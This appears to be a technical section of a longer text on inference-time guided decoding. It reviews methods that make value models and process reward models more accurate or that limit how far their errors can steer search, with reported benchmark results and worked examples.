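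## Improving the scorer and limiting its influence

Unlike sampling, the remedies in this section keep the usual rules for selecting prefixes. Some make the scores more accurate, and others limit how much a wrong score can affect the output, as reward caps do in token-level decoding.

### Retraining the value model on guided text

A value model trained on unguided text becomes less accurate once it guides decoding, because the program reaches unfamiliar prefixes and continues them differently. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, address both problems with a loop:

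1. Sample four answers per prompt from the base model and score each with a fixed reward model.
2. Train the value model to predict the final reward from every prefix.
3. Use the value model to guide the base model, with a guidance weight of 2, and sample four new answers per prompt.
4. Score the new answers with the same reward model and train the value model again.

In the earlier example, token A always leads to a reward of 1, and token B leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance, so both have a value of 1 under the base model. A guided program that has written B goes on to the reward of 2 about 98 percent of the time. Retraining therefore corrects B's value to 1.96, which raises the chance of choosing B from 50 to 87 percent. This overshoots the ideal for whole responses, which is 79 percent, because the new value leaves out the penalty for departing from the base model after B.

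The summarization tests used a 3B base model, and the dialogue tests used an 8B one. The table gives the average reward when the value model guides a beam search over short blocks of text.

| Source of the values | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model applied to prefixes (ARGS) | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Value model trained once on unguided text (FUDGE) | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| Four answers per prompt, no retraining | 4.25 | 2.8 |
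| Four answers per prompt, retrained once | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Retraining raised the reward by 0.3 in dialogue but by only 0.05 on summaries, where sampling more answers per prompt helped more. A third round of training raised the dialogue reward only to 3.15. Training used eight times as much computation as FUDGE, as we would expect with four answers per prompt in each of two rounds.

It is less clear whether retraining removes the scorer's errors or shifts them to other prefixes. When guidance leads to an overrated prefix, the next round trains the scorer on that prefix with the reward its answer received, which lowers the prefix's score. The program then moves towards whatever prefix now scores highest, which may also be overrated. The small gain from the third round suggests that the program could reach few such prefixes at this guidance weight.

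Retraining doesn't correct errors in the reward model, because the same reward model labels every round. If it overrates a certain kind of answer, retraining makes the value model better at finding such answers. The dialogue test showed no sign of this. GPT-4 preferred the guided replies to the base model's in 77.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 64.9 percent for FUDGE.

Heavier guidance could still expose such errors. On summaries, the rewards of the three competing methods fell once KL divergence from the base model exceeded 0.4, while the retrained model still reached a reward of about 3.5 at 0.8. A falling reward is a sign of over-steering, so retraining seems to help prevent it. Testing for overoptimization would require GPT-4's preferences at increasing guidance weights, but Liu, Li and colleagues give only one figure per method. The summaries and dialogue replies were also short,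 limited to 64 and 128 tokens.

Training the scorer on varied text may help as much as training it on guided text. In a test with 200 harmful prompts, an uncensored Llama model answered safely 65 percent of the time. Guiding it with a value model trained on a safety-trained model's answers raised this to 81 percent, and using a value model trained on the uncensored model's own answers raised it to 86 percent. The second value model was also slightly better at guiding the safety-trained model. The researchers suspect this is because the uncensored model's answers were more diverse.

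### Scorers that reason before they score

Most PRMs read a partial solution once and output a number, so a fluent but wrong step can easily get a high score. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained ThinkPRM, a scorer that first writes out a check of every step. The program then appends a question about whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

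A reasoning model doesn't judge solutions well without training. When asked to judge solutions to olympiad problems, a 1.5B reasoning model gave no usable verdict in 51 percent of its outputs. In many of these, it got stuck in loops or tried to solve the problem from scratch. The model was then trained on 1,000 checks of PRM800K solutions. A larger model wrote the checks, which were kept only if their verdicts matched the human label at every step. After this training, the 1.5B model failed to give a verdict only 1.4 percent of the time.

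The way the team filtered the checks mattered more than their number. In a larger experiment, 65,000 checks that agreed with the step labels produced a much better scorer for beam search than 128,000 checks that agreed only with the correctness of the final answer.

In the main beam search test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempted 100 problems from MATH-500, and the program returned the most common final answer among the beams. Accuracy was about 5 points higher with the 1.5B ThinkPRM than with an ordinary PRM built from the same model, even though the ordinary PRM was trained on about 90 times as many step labels. At 16 beams, ThinkPRM beat the best public PRM in the comparison by more than 7 points. Averaging the scores from four independent checks added more than 5 points.

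With 100 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so ThinkPRM's consistent lead is more convincing than any one gap. The searches were also small. Snell and colleagues saw the clearest damage at 256 candidates, and ThinkPRM's results don't show whether its lead would hold at that size.

Best-of-n results suggest that a scorer that reasons before judging may be harder to overoptimize. On 86 graduate-level physics questions, accuracy with an ordinary process reward model (PRM) dropped sharply when the number of samples reached 32, and accuracy with ThinkPRM, which writes out its reasoning, ended 8 points higher. Neither scorer had trained on physics, so reasoning may help most on unfamiliar text.

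ThinkPRM's drawback is that it generates a lot of extra text. Each check is typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. A search that scores 16 prefixes in each of 20 rounds would need 320 checks, or at least 320,000 tokens. If the base model's steps average 50 tokens, that is 20 times as much text as the base model writes.

ThinkPRM has three weaknesses that matter particularly for search. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so the ranking of several accepted prefixes can depend on tiny differences. Once it has judged one step to be wrong, it is more likely to reject later steps, which could penalize a solution that corrects itself. It also scores whether a step is correct rather than how likely the step is to lead to a correct answer.

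### Calibrated scores and adaptive budgets

A scorer is calibrated if prefixes that it scores at 0.7 lead to a correct answer 70 percent of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that beam search and best-of-n don't need calibration, because they use only the ranking of the scores, and an adjustment that preserves the ranking doesn't affect them. Calibration matters when a program uses the size of a score, for instance in softmax selection or in deciding how many answers to generate.

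Park and colleagues found that PRMs usually overestimate the chance of success, especially with weak base models and hard problems. To correct this, they had each base model write eight solutions to each of 500 problems and complete every prefix eight times. They then trained the PRM to predict several quantiles of the success rate. For quantile β, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

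where p is the measured success rate and r is the prediction. With β = 0.1, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an equally large underestimate. The model therefore learns a cautious number that the true rate should exceed nine times out of ten. On AIME problems with a 7B Qwen base model, the mean squared error of the median prediction fell from 0.289 to 0.072.

The cautious estimate then sets the budget. If one answer is correct with probability p, the number of independent answers needed for a chance C of at least one correct answer is

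N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 99 percent, the formula gives 2 answers at p = 0.9, 7 at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. It guarantees coverage, but guarantees accuracy only if the scorer can always pick out a correct answer.

With a limit of 64 answers and a Qwen PRM, the rule saved a lot of computation on MATH-500. For the 7B Qwen model, it used 23 percent of the full budget and reached 83.7 percent accuracy, compared with 85.4 percent for best-of-64. Without calibration, the PRM overestimated the chance of success so much that the rule generated about one answer per problem, and accuracy was no better than with a single sample. With calibration, the rule used more than 90 percent of the budget on AIME.

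Results with a weaker scorer, ReasonEval-7B, are more relevant to overoptimization. The table below shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 for different average numbers of answers. In the two middle columns, the budget rule set the number of answers for each problem, using uncalibrated scores for the smaller budgets and calibrated scores for the larger ones. The original scorer always picked the final answer.

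| Base model | 1 answer | About 5 | 10 to 13 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 79.9 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 67.3 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 53.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 75.6 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 62.8 |

The highest score in a pool cannot fall as the pool grows, so the losses at 64 answers are overoptimization in the strict sense. Smaller pools reduced the harm, but the last two models would have done better without the scorer. Calibration cannot detect this, because it corrects the estimated chance that an answer is right but does not change the faulty ranking.

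In beam search, the rule reduces the number of continuations when even the least promising surviving prefix has a good chance of success. With eight prefixes and a lowest estimate of 0.3, the target is a total of 13 continuations, so each prefix gets two instead of eight. The rule changed accuracy on MATH-500 by about a point or less for four of the six base models. For R1-Distill-Llama, accuracy rose from 70.2 to 85.4 percent while the search generated 40 percent as much, and for R1-Distill-Qwen it rose from 82.8 to 87.4 percent.

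Overoptimization at the full budget could explain these jumps, but so could a loss of variety or searches that often ended without an answer. Each result comes from a single run, and the program selected prefixes only at every fifth step to save time. The jumps are too large to be chance on 500 problems, so the experiment is worth repeating with the scores of the returned answers also recorded.

### Guiding only at uncertain tokens

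Token-level guidance normally adjusts every token, including those where grammar or context leaves little choice. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply it only where the base model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

E = −Σ p(z | s) log p(z | s)

and guide a token only if E exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually about 1. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 and gets no guidance, while an even choice among three has an entropy of 1.10 and does.

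Guiding only the tokens where the base model's entropy reaches a threshold reduces the number of scoring errors that can affect an answer, and it protects tokens the base model is confident about. The method can't help when the base model is confidently wrong, because those tokens never reach the threshold. Hu and colleagues also tried choosing tokens at random, by position in the answer, and by attention patterns. Entropy worked best overall, although guiding the first tokens did nearly as well for refusing harmful requests.

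The method usually worked best when it guided between 20 and 80 percent of tokens. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4o graded replies to 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, which tests helpfulness, and 100 from HEx-PHI, which contains harmful requests.

| Base model and prompts | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
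| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, HEx-PHI | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HEx-PHI | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |

Most of the differences between the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance. The most interesting result is for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, where guiding every token raised the average reward from 2.39 to 9.70 but barely changed GPT-4o's grade. Guiding only uncertain tokens raised the reward to 11.07 and the grade by half a point. GPT-4o's grades are better evidence than the rewards, because the reward model used for this measurement is from the same Skywork family as the one that supplied the training labels, and the two may make the same errors.

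Sparse guidance also gave better results than guiding every token when the guidance weight was high. With every token guided, increasing the weight substantially lowered the reward of both Qwen models on AlpacaEval.

Part of the method's success comes from its value model. The usual training objective asks the score of every prefix to match the final reward. Hu and colleagues instead ask only that the average score over all prefixes match it:

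((1/T) Σ V(sₜ) − R)²

where T is the number of tokens and R the reward. With every token guided, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's reward on AlpacaEval from 3.13 to 5.53. In principle, the objective permits almost any pattern of prefix scores with the right average, so the team checked whether the scores meant anything. They inserted a nonsense phrase halfway through each response. In one set of responses, the new value model scored the phrase 4.8 standard deviations below the surrounding text, compared with 1.3 for a value model trained the usual way.

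The value model must score ten candidates for each guided token. The team estimates that guiding every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary decoding, and guiding a fifth of them takes about twice as much. With a fifth of tokens guided, the method roughly matched best-of-8. When combined with best-of-n, it was 5.5 to 18.9 times faster than best-of-n alone at the same quality, but used about twice the memory. The main comparisons covered searches with at most eight candidates and replies of up to 256 tokens, so the effect on long reasoning is unknown.

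### Separate trees and weighted votes

In 2024, Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* described a simple way to stop one overrated step from taking over a search. The team had reproduced Snell and colleagues' beam search experiments with open models and saw in the search trees that a single high-scoring step could fill the whole beam with its continuations.

Diverse verifier tree search divides the budget among independent trees. With 16 candidates per round and four per tree, there are four trees. Each tree keeps only its highest-scoring candidate at every step and samples four continuations from it. A step that the scorer overrates can ruin its own tree but not the other three. But the search can't move its budget from a poor tree to a good one.

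The team tested Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500 with budgets from 1 to 256, the widest range for any method in this section. Ordinary beam search did better at small budgets, while the separate trees did better at large ones. The trees helped most on easy and medium problems at large budgets, where ordinary beam search had done worse than best-of-n. Weighted best-of-n also consistently beat the plain version, especially at large budgets.

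In such score-weighted voting, as the number of samples grows, the total score for answer a, divided by the number of samples, approaches

P(a) × (average score of samples that give a)

where P(a) is the base model's chance of giving that answer. A rare answer with an inflated score therefore carries little weight. In the coat tree, weighted voting approaches 100 percent accuracy as the sample grows, though slowly because the two leading totals are close.

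Separate trees need this kind of vote to be fully effective. In the earlier example, 1 percent of candidates are traps that outscore everything else, so a tree with ten steps and four candidates per step has a 33 percent chance of containing a trap. Suppose each of four trees returns the correct answer unless it contains a trap.

| Final selection | Chance of returning the correct answer |
|---|---|
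| Highest score | 20% |
| Vote, if trapped trees all give the same wrong answer | 60% |
| Vote, if trapped trees all give different wrong answers | 89% |

(In a two-against-two tie, the table assumes that the trapped answer wins because its scores are higher.) Voting protects well against scattered errors but less well against shared ones, and it fails completely if the base model has a common misconception. If a wrong answer appears in 60 percent of samples with an average score of 0.5, it beats a correct answer that appears in 30 percent with an average score of 0.9, however many samples the program draws.

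Voting is less useful on very hard problems, perhaps because correct answers are rare. On AIME 2024, Khalifa and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring solution worked better than weighted voting for every scorer they tried. Voting adds almost no computation, but the program has to recognise equivalent answers, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, and it can't be used for essays or conversation.

### Exact checks at the end

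For some tasks, a program can check finished answers exactly, as a proof checker does for proofs. An exact check never accepts a wrong answer, so wrong answers with inflated scores in the final pool do no harm if the program checks every candidate. Unit tests are less reliable because wrong programs sometimes pass them.

An exact check can't recover answers from branches the search has discarded. In the coat tree with a beam width of 3, the check rejects C1 and accepts B1, the next highest-scoring answer. With a width of 1, the search keeps only branch A, so the check rejects all three finished answers and the program has nothing to return.

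When an exact check is available, plain sampling can do better than search, because all that matters is coverage, or whether at least one candidate answer is correct. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on MATH, with an exact check and 32 answers per problem, value-guided search would have solved about 20 percentage points fewer problems than repeated sampling.

Running the search again helps if its proposals vary enough for a correct prefix to survive some of the time. Park and colleagues' budget formula gives the number of runs needed, where p is the chance that one run ends with a correct answer. Suppose guidance raises p from 10 to 30 percent, but a guided run generates eight times as much text as a single sample. A 99 percent chance of at least one correct answer then takes 13 guided runs, which generate as much text as 104 samples, while plain sampling needs only 44. If guidance instead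 raises p from 1 to 10 percent, the guided runs generate as much text as 352 samples, while plain sampling needs 459.

If the scorer rejects every correct route on every run, p is zero and no number of runs will help. Exact checks on intermediate steps would not solve this either, because a correct step can still lead to a dead end, as branch A does.
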